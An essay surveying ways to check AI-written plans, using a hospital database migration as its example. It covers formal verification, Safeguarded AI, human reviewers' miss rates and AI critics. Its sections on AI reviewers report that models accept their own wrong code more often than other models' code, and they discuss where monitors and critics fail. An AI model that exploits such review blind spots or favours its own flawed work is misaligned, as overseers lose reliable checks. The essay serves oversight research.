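Few hospitals employ anyone who can write a formal model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested whether language models could write one. They took plans in plain English from an existing set of planning problems and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The model translated each plan into a Kripke structure, which is a map of possible situations and the moves between them. It also translated the goal into a formula. A program called NuSMV then searched for a way the plan could violate the formula. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model directly whether the plan was valid.

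| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall (R), the share of valid plans that the method accepts. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. With translation, GPT-5 had a precision of 99.44% and a recall of 93.34%, so few of the plans it accepted were flawed, but it rejected about one valid plan in fifteen.

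Accuracy and F1 leave out the plans without a verdict, most of which had a translation that NuSMV couldn't read. If all the plans without a verdict count as failures, accuracy falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

Both models did better when they judged the plans directly, and GPT-5 took a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues still favour translation because a direct judgement has no formal guarantee. A person can also inspect the translation, and the program will give the same verdict on it every time. But the guarantee covers only the translated plan. In some cases GPT-5's translation passed NuSMV's check without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do.

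The test was also easier than the hospital's task in one respect, because the English descriptions already stated what each action required and changed. For the hospital, a model would have to supply those rules itself. It could easily turn "compare the record counts" into "the copy is correct", and a reviewer who saw only the verdict would not see the mistake.

The formulas in the study had the form F(goal), which means that the goal becomes true at some point. The original hospital plan satisfies F(clinics use the new database), deletion and all. To protect the appointments, the hospital needs a formula that begins with G, which means "at every point":

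G(old database exists or a tested backup exists).

The plan violates this as soon as step 5 runs. Translating the plan would not produce this formula, because the plan never mentions backups. People at the hospital should write such rules before any plan arrives, and the model that writes the plan shouldn't be able to edit them. The model can still translate the steps, and a reviewer can check the translation by comparing the five lines of English with the five formal actions. Once the plan has been revised to include a backup, the reviewer can also test the check by removing that action from the formal version. If the program still accepts the plan, there is an error in the rules or the translation.

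### Proofs that nobody has read

The strongest case for accepting an opaque model's output comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

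The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced a day later that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file.
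- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in Alpöge's code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

The last check matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert file so that any malicious code in Alpöge's library couldn't interfere.

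People still had to read the statement, though nobody had to understand the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard from eight days earlier, shows how reading the statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but would not accept a proof of it.

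A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a program can prove it. If the hospital's specification said only that no record in the new database may differ from its counterpart in the old one, an empty database would satisfy it.

Sometimes the code proves a real result that isn't the one readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

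Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis uses definitions that many people have already checked. But the proof by the company Axiom Math of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks Axiom's success in proving the statement is the best evidence that the statement is right.

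Lean has made it almost unnecessary to read proofs, and models have made formal proofs much faster to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September 2026, took 11 days and 13 million lines.

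Plans can't benefit as much. The hospital's formal model describes machines in a building, and it can be wrong even if a program checks the plan carefully, for example because someone forgot to mention a laboratory. A correct proof about the whole numbers doesn't carry this risk, because the definitions settle what the theorem is about.

### davidad's proposal to model the world

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants to use formal checking even for plans with enormous consequences. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates three jobs that a single AI agent might otherwise do together. People and AI systems first build a formal model of the relevant part of the world from scientific data, and a formal statement of what people want. Another system then searches for a course of action that does well according to both, and a checking program puts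 limits on how badly it could go. Nothing acts in the real world until these steps are done. AI can help with the search and speed up the checking, but it can't affect whether the checker's answer is correct.

davidad has called that draft largely outdated since 2024, but the basic structure survives. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalised it into a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

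The world model doesn't have to be exact. davidad wants a whole set of models that is wide enough to include something close to reality, and requires the plan to be safe in all of them. If M is the set and ε is the largest acceptable risk, the verifier has to show that

P(harm | plan, m) ≤ ε for every model m in M.

For example, the original hospital plan fits into the weekend if the copy averages at least about 75,500 records an hour. The verifier would accept the timing if trials put the speed between 80,000 and 120,000, but it would reject the plan if the speed could fall to 70,000.

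This approach could also deal with the laboratory. Suppose the verifier's model allows any system with permission to write to the old database to do so at any time. The verifier would find a case in which a record changes after the copy, and would reject the plan until it included a step to withdraw those permissions. This would work even if nobody knew that the laboratory was one of those systems, but whoever wrote the model would have to think of allowing for such writes. If the model allowed for every possible event, including the failure of both databases and every backup at once, the verifier would reject every plan.

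### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical safety guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

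The programme has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, davidad explained why he had stopped the part that would have developed specialised AI systems. General models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for projects that control physical systems.

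davidad is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. There is some precedent for this. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter that can carry people. The ARIA programme ends in late 2027.

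For now, the programme mostly concerns software, where a formal model can closely match what it describes. It can't yet check a general plan for a hospital or a power grid. Ammann also expects that as programs do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. davidad grants that people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines. He hopes that good specifications will be short and that people can share the work, as programmers do when they review each other's code.

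### Is the world model the hard part?

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why. He isn't hostile to formal methods in general, and he maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use. But he thinks some proposals are far beyond present science, such as requiring DNA synthesisers to prove that each sequence is harmless to people. Biologists don't know nearly enough about what DNA does to write that specification.

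*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model of the world, but argues that a cautious model can be true without being complete. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The paper also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this approach they are at least written down.

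Hatfield-Dodds seems right about where the work lies. One team in the ARIA programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain while building its models and looking for uses for them. If someone at the hospital held similar interviews, a person from the laboratory would probably mention the system that writes to the old database, and the hospital could fix the plan without a formal model. For a plan that covers a single weekend, a week of these conversations is probably more useful than a week of writing formulas.

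A formal model is easier to justify when an organisation reviews many similar plans. Once the hospital has written the rule about backups, a program can apply it to every later database move with almost no extra work, whichever AI model wrote the plan. The assumptions are also in one place, where the laboratory's staff can correct them.

The reply to the critics adds a safeguard, a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious course if they differ. In the hospital, a program could watch the old database for writes from any account other than the copying software's, though only until step 5. It would detect the laboratory's first change on Friday night or Saturday, while staff could still call off the move and reopen bookings in the old database.

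## Have people read the plan, and know what they miss

A person who reads the hospital's plan can object to a risk that a validator will miss because nobody put it into the formal model, such as deleting the old database when the clinics have used the new one for only an hour. But reviewers also miss a great deal, and they are often confident about the flawed plans they accept.

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need plans whose flaws they already know. They can then calculate a reviewer's miss rate and false rejection rate (the share of sound plans the reviewer rejects). They need both because a reviewer who rejected every plan would have a miss rate of zero.

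### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted how often each task ended correctly.

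| Task | Plan as written | Plan after editing | Correct result, no involvement | Editing only | Checking actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
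| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing improved the currency exchange plan, which had put two transactions into one numbered step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left out the second transaction. A few participants noticed and split the step. Editing made no clear difference to the credit card plan and made the other four worse, including all three that had started with full marks. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, so some of them probably removed details that the assistant needed.

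Checking each action made a clear improvement only for the trip to Japan. The plan for that trip was good, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even participants who could correct the assistant's choice got the right trip less than a quarter of the time.

The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The currency plan failed every time for the two groups who couldn't edit it, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it. A tutorial had explained the rule that the plan broke. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust match the plans' quality any better, and for the alarms it made the match worse.

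Only 3–21% of participants distrusted the other two flawed plans, but those figures make people look worse at judging plans than they were. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time when left alone, so trusting that plan was usually reasonable. The participants also had little at stake, since a good plan or a correct result earned them five pence. Hospital staff might be more careful with their own appointments.

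### Automation bias

People tend to trust automated systems too much and so check them too little, which psychologists call automation bias. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, describes how this bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss what the system has left out (errors of omission). Accepting the record count as proof of a good copy would be an error of commission, and failing to notice that the hospital's plan has no backup would be an error of omission.

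Spinellis also points out that programmers who don't understand a system can't get far in changing it without AI, so their lack of understanding shows as they work. But a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, and nothing will reveal this at the time. People also judge their own understanding poorly. They overestimate how well they could explain a sewing machine or a photocopier, and may do the same with a database migration.

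The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced silent defects. They were often highly confident even when they had missed a silent defect. Many checked the work in generic ways that couldn't expose the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. The hospital's record count is this kind of generic check.

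### Explanations and second drafts

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans in each of four conditions. In one condition, a conventional planning program wrote the plans, and all were correct. GPT-4o wrote the plans in the other three conditions, and half of those were correct.

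When people saw only GPT-4o's plans, they judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly. Adding an explanation raised the average to 1.76, a statistically significant improvement. In the last condition, people picked one of two steps and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. The average was 1.38, though the drop from 1.52 could easily be chance (p = 0.285).

The improvement doesn't show that a model's own account of its plan helps, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Each explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. People given an explanation were therefore told the answer before they judged the plan, unlike people who saw only the plan. Surprisingly, those given explanations still got 12% of their judgements wrong.

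We can roughly estimate the miss rate from the other scores. People also scored 1.76 out of 2 on the conventional program's plans, which were all sound, so they rejected about 12% of them. If they rejected GPT-4o's sound plans equally often, they accepted 88% of those. To reach 76% overall (1.52 out of 2), they must then have rejected about 64% of the flawed plans, since (88 + 64)/2 = 76. That implies they missed about 36% of the flawed plans, even though the plans were short and set in a tiny world whose rules everyone had just learned.

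In the rewriting condition, average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o's plans without a rewrite, although this difference wasn't significant either. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed the rewrite had fixed the plan and so judged it less critically. But the same model had written both versions, and nobody had told it what was wrong with the first. A reviewer who sends the hospital's plan back should check the new version as carefully as the old one.

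### Choosing between two plans

A reviewer might ask for two plans and take the better one. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which plan is better. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. Then 126 users said which plan they thought would help them more, and followed one chosen at random, with a calculator or web search available. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

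Skilled users can succeed with a poor plan, so the researchers estimated skill and difficulty together, using a model from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = σ(γ(θ − β)).

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A similar formula covers the time taken. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful.

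The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also tried other ways to predict which plan was more helpful, including GPT-4o's opinion and the success of an AI agent following the same plans, but none was more than 63% accurate. Users couldn't pick the plan that suited them personally either, since they did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected.

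A reviewer at an approval prompt usually chooses a plan for an agent to carry out. The plan that users preferred was the better one for the GPT-4o agent on 55% of the maths questions and 49% of the trivia questions.

For 129 of the 300 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues went through all 129 and found some recurring reasons:

- **Problems that appear only in use.** One question concerned the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but the search led one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.
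- **Attractive wording.** A question asked for the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. Users liked a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit", but searching for that phrase sent five of them to the wrong page. The duller "major films" worked every time.
- **Familiar methods.** A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers in each, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages. Most users preferred to work with season totals and divide at the end, but only 30% of those who followed that plan were right first time. The other plan starts with 345/15 = 23 points a game, subtracts 14 and divides by 3, and everyone who used it got the answer, 3.

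Users also favoured shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Developers train models on preferences much like these.

The researchers had checked the plans by hand, so users were mostly choosing between two reasonable ones. When users failed with the least helpful plans, they had usually carried out a correct step badly. So the study shows that people can't tell from reading a plan how well it will work, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step.

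### Approval rates

Companies that use planning agents can easily count how many plans people approve. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports such a count from the software company Atlassian, where engineers tried a tool called HULA on 663 tasks. HULA wrote plans for 527 of them, and engineers approved 433 of those plans, or 82%. Engineers could edit a plan before approving it, and HULA then went on to write the code.

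HULA produced code for 376 of the approved plans. Engineers submitted the code for colleagues to review in 95 cases, and 56 of those changes became part of the company's software. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the proposed changes accurately matched the task description. Many engineers probably approved a plan to see what code would come out, which is sensible when code is easy to produce and throw away, but the hospital can't approve a deletion just to see what happens.

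Even if every approval had been a considered judgement, the rate wouldn't show how many flaws the engineers caught. Let f be the share of plans that are flawed, m the miss rate and r the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = fm + (1 − f)(1 − r).

Engineers would approve 82% of the plans if 18% were flawed and they rejected exactly those. They would also approve 82% if half the plans were flawed and they accepted all the sound ones and 64% of the flawed ones. They could even reach 82% by approving plans at random, without reading any.

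Records of finished work have the same weakness, because a reviewer who read every line and found nothing to change would leave the same record as one who didn't look. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 364 code changes that agents proposed and software projects accepted. In 79% of them, there was no visible feedback to the agent and no edits by a reviewer. Some human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 changes by GitHub's Copilot and 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

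Approval rates should also rise as models improve, even if reviewers get no better at finding faults. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) had three models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. A reviewer who approved every GPT-5-mini plan would be right 97.5% of the time.

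That makes careful review harder to keep up. Suppose a reviewer catches two thirds of the flawed plans and wrongly rejects one sound plan in ten. That reviewer would reject about 3 flawed plans and 20 sound ones out of GPT-5-mini's 200. Colleagues would soon learn that most objections were mistaken, and the reviewer might stop objecting.

### Planted errors in radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy has much better measurements of what reviewers miss. A medical physicist checks each patient's radiation plan before treatment begins. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) planted errors in six mock treatment charts and gave the charts to eight physicists, who caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58–75%). The rate may be lower in real clinical practice. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* cites Gopan's group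 as finding that the check caught 38% of the errors it could have caught.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with machine-made plans. Their software outlines the organs and plans the treatment, but a person has to enter the dose and the safety margin (the extra tissue to irradiate around the target). The researchers made 20 prostate plans, entering wrong values for five of them, and five physicists reviewed all 20.

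The physicists were fairly good at noticing a dose of 66 gray where the standard was 60, and none of them questioned a correct dose. The paper reports that they caught 80% of wrong doses, but its list of planted errors contains only two wrong doses, which would make the detection rate 7 out of 10.

Errors in margins were much harder to catch. The standard was 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere, and four plans used 3 mm all round. Two physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. The physicist with 14 false alarms flagged 18 of the 20 plans in total, so those flags gave the clinic almost no information about which margins were wrong.

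A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but checking a margin means measuring a three-dimensional shape, and different software draws the same margin slightly differently. The plans' own figures didn't help, because the faulty plans met their dose targets within the regions drawn in them. Within the correct region, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

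Court and colleagues also tried labelling the regions in half the plans as having a standard or non-standard margin. This made no difference, possibly because the physicists didn't expect to find such information in a region's name.

### What has helped reviewers

The best evidence is for checklists aimed at known failures. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues gave eight physicists ten machine-made radiotherapy plans, five of which contained planted errors. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more with a checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because all the physicists used the checklist second.

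The physicists found the 90-item list too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 randomly assigned trainees. Trainees caught 53% of errors without the list and 70% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants reported no change in review time. But Nealon and colleagues counted only the errors caught, not false alarms, which the lists may also have increased.

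A hospital's list could be much shorter than 18 items. Its questions might be which accounts can write to the old database, when somebody last restored the backup, and which errors the plan's own checks would miss.

Making reviewers answer questions also seems to help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a key step changed were more helpful, but those questions worked less well. Using both sets may be counterproductive.

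Showing reviewers the agent's assumptions may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. Similarly, developers using Waypoint became more willing to proceed but did not score better on a quiz. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to ask the hospital's reviewer to write down what the plan assumes about other systems before showing them the agent's list.

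Adding different kinds of checks also helps. Nealon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicists' plan review alone caught 63% of errors, while the full series of checks, including reviews by doctors and therapists and a measurement of the beam, caught 97%. For the hospital, a receptionist and someone from the laboratory would probably add more than a second database engineer.

Some errors are easier to prevent than to catch. After their study, Court's group began changing the software to fill in each clinic's usual margins and to warn anyone who alters them. The group hasn't yet tested how well this works.

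An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss flaws by planting some in copies of real plans, as long as it withdraws the copies before anyone can carry them out. It needs to plant a fair number. If reviewers catch all n planted flaws, the upper end of a 95% interval for their miss rate, by the method Gopan's group used, is about 3.84/(n + 3.84). Catching ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 28%, and reviewers would have to catch 35 out of 35 to bring the upper end below 10%.

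### Which errors people catch

The table ranks errors by how often people caught them in ordinary review. "No data" means none of these studies measured the rate. Most rates come from a few reviewers, and the 0% for the wrong scan has a confidence interval that reaches 39%. In the rows from He's study, "caught" means only that people distrusted the plan, whether or not they knew what was wrong with it. The errors in the last four rows resemble those that matter most in the hospital's plan.

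| Error | Caught in ordinary review | Caught with a checklist | Sound plans wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams centred on the wrong point, visible in an image | 93% | No data | No data | Gopan and colleagues |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% | No data | No data | Gopan and colleagues |
| Invalid quality test | 85% | No data | No data | Gopan and colleagues |
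| Wrong dose entered at the start | 70–80% | No data | 0% | Court and colleagues |
| Wrong safety margin | 60% | No data | 39% | Court and colleagues |
| Target area not properly covered | 50% (trainees 0%) | 100% (trainees 17%) | No data | Nealon and colleagues |
| Beams centred on the wrong point in the planning software | 38% | No data | No data | Gopan and colleagues |
| Overall dose scaled wrongly | 25% | 75% | No data | Nealon and colleagues |
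| Missing look-up step | 11–21% | No data | 3–19% | He and colleagues |
| Two actions in a step that allows one | 11–20% | No data | 3–19% | He and colleagues |
| Final step that the software can't perform | 3–10% | No data | 3–19% | He and colleagues |
| Wrong scan used | 0% | No data | No data | Gopan and colleagues |
| False premise that only another team could correct | No data | No data | No data | None |
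| Irreversible step without a backup | No data | No data | No data | None |
| Check too weak to detect the failure | No data | No data | No data | None |
| Steps that are safe separately but dangerous together | No data | No data | No data | None |

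## Have other models review the plan

A second model can read the hospital's plan and list objections within a minute. Some of them may be wrong, and the list may leave out the worst flaw. But the list would still be very useful to a reviewer who has only checked the arithmetic if it pointed out that step 5 deletes the old database without a backup.

The case for such critics builds on Christiano's point that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes an early test in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques from a language model, though he called the effect subtle.

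Google already has a second agent criticise and refine every plan that its coding agent, Jules, will carry out without human approval (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If that is a relative reduction, an agent that used to fail 20% of its tasks would now fail about 18%.

A critic is useful only if it notices things the author missed. If both assume that matching record counts prove a good copy, the critic will approve step 3 for the same reason the author wrote it. A person also has to be able to settle the critic's objections. Anyone can confirm "Step 3 only counts records" by reading step 3, but "The migration may not be robust enough" gives them nothing to check. Even a precise objection can be hard to settle. Leike mentions bugs that show up only in a complicated test, so someone has to check the test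 as well.

### Asking a model whether the work is correct

The simplest way to use a second model is to ask whether the work is correct and go by its verdict. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this on finished code. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations that coding agents had produced from written requests. Half were wrong, according to tests hidden from the reviewers. For each wrong implementation, the set also included a correct one of the same request by the same agent. The reviewers weren't told who had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests before accepting it, rejecting it or abstaining.

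The ten models judged correctly 53% of the time, while accepting every implementation would have scored 50%. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

Someone who tested these models only on wrong code would choose a strict one. The table compares the strict GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the lenient models. Its last two rows assume a 20% chance, before the review, that an implementation is wrong. If a model rejects a share w of wrong implementations and a share c of correct ones, the chance after a rejection is

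0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8c).

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementations rejected | 23% | 60% |
| Correct implementations rejected | 8% | 58% |
| Chance that the code is wrong after a rejection | 42% | 20% |
| Chance that the code is wrong after an acceptance | 17% | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected far more of the wrong code than Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdict is almost no evidence of whether code is correct. Opus 5.5 seldom objected. Its objections deserve attention, but its approval is very weak evidence that code is correct.

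The 53% figure is for implementations and may not apply to plans. A five-step plan is much shorter than most code, but a critic can't run it to see what happens. Reviewers still need to test a critic on sound plans as well as flawed ones, and to be wary of its approval.

The case for critics rests on their specific objections rather than their verdicts, and a test is about as specific as an objection can be. Cuadron and Gupta also looked at the tests that the reviewers wrote. Depending on the reviewer, those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of pairs.

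### One reliable message that something failed

The reviews were a side experiment in a larger study of agents working alone. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request started from whatever code the agent had left behind, and nobody told the agent whether its work was correct. Agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time on already checked code, but only 51% of the chains.

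The researchers then told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work. Completion rose to 59%, with individual models gaining between 1 and 22 percentage points. However, the share of chains in which agents broke something that had worked before also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. In further tests on two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed.

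Those messages came from the hidden tests, so they never flagged correct work. To test the effect of false alarms, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half erased most of the gain. The strict reviewers also rejected about half of the correct code, and they accepted 40–55% of the wrong code. Using one of them instead of the tests would probably have achieved very little.

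The damage can be worse if the reviewer's changes go straight into the work. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports on a trial in which Codex reviewed Claude's work. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's failures but broke 13 correct solutions, so the share of tasks that passed fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A model reviewing the hospital's plan should therefore only raise objections, and a person should decide which ones the author has to act on.

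### Errors that author and critic share

The three strict reviewers were more lenient with their own code. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models', even though nothing in the files identified the author. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. A model that has misread a request will probably misread it again when it reviews the result.

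OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write code and to review every code change made inside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). More than 80% of developers' reactions to the model's review comments were positive. This is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many problems the reviewer missed, because developers can only react to the comments it makes. Trębacz also found that the reviewer did much better when it could see the whole project instead of only the change. A plan's critic should likewise be able to read the files and documents the plan concerns.

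In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model would catch more errors. The test used 30 pieces of work from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may just be the better reviewer. A cheap model from Google did no better than Opus 4.6, despite being different. Song also couldn't verify the origin of all the Opus records.

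In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI reviewers caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

The seven errors that everyone missed are a bad sign, though. If all the errors had been equally hard and the reviewers had missed them independently, all eleven would have missed only about 1 error in 6,500. All seven were omissions that Litvak made by deleting something from a paper. In one case, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer asked about it. The hospital plan's missing backup and the unmentioned laboratory are omissions too. A critic may well ask about the backup, since advice on moving databases constantly mentions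 backups, but it has nothing similar to prompt a question about the laboratory.

Adding more AI reviewers also brings less variety than adding people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two people. The AI reviewers were still useful, because about a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made.

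Giving the critic different information may matter more than choosing a different model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied agents that proposed changes to simulated computer systems. Some proposals were unsafe, often because the agent had read out-of-date information. Two checks had to approve each proposal, and the first always used data from the same source as the agent. The researchers varied the second:

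| Second check | Unsafe proposals that passed both checks |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Two different models that relied on the same out-of-date source approved 81.7% of the unsafe proposals. Letting one of them read an independent source cut that to 7.3%. The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and in a further test they were poor at answering questions about financial tables. The independent source didn't help there, because a critic has to be competent at the task before better information can improve its judgement.

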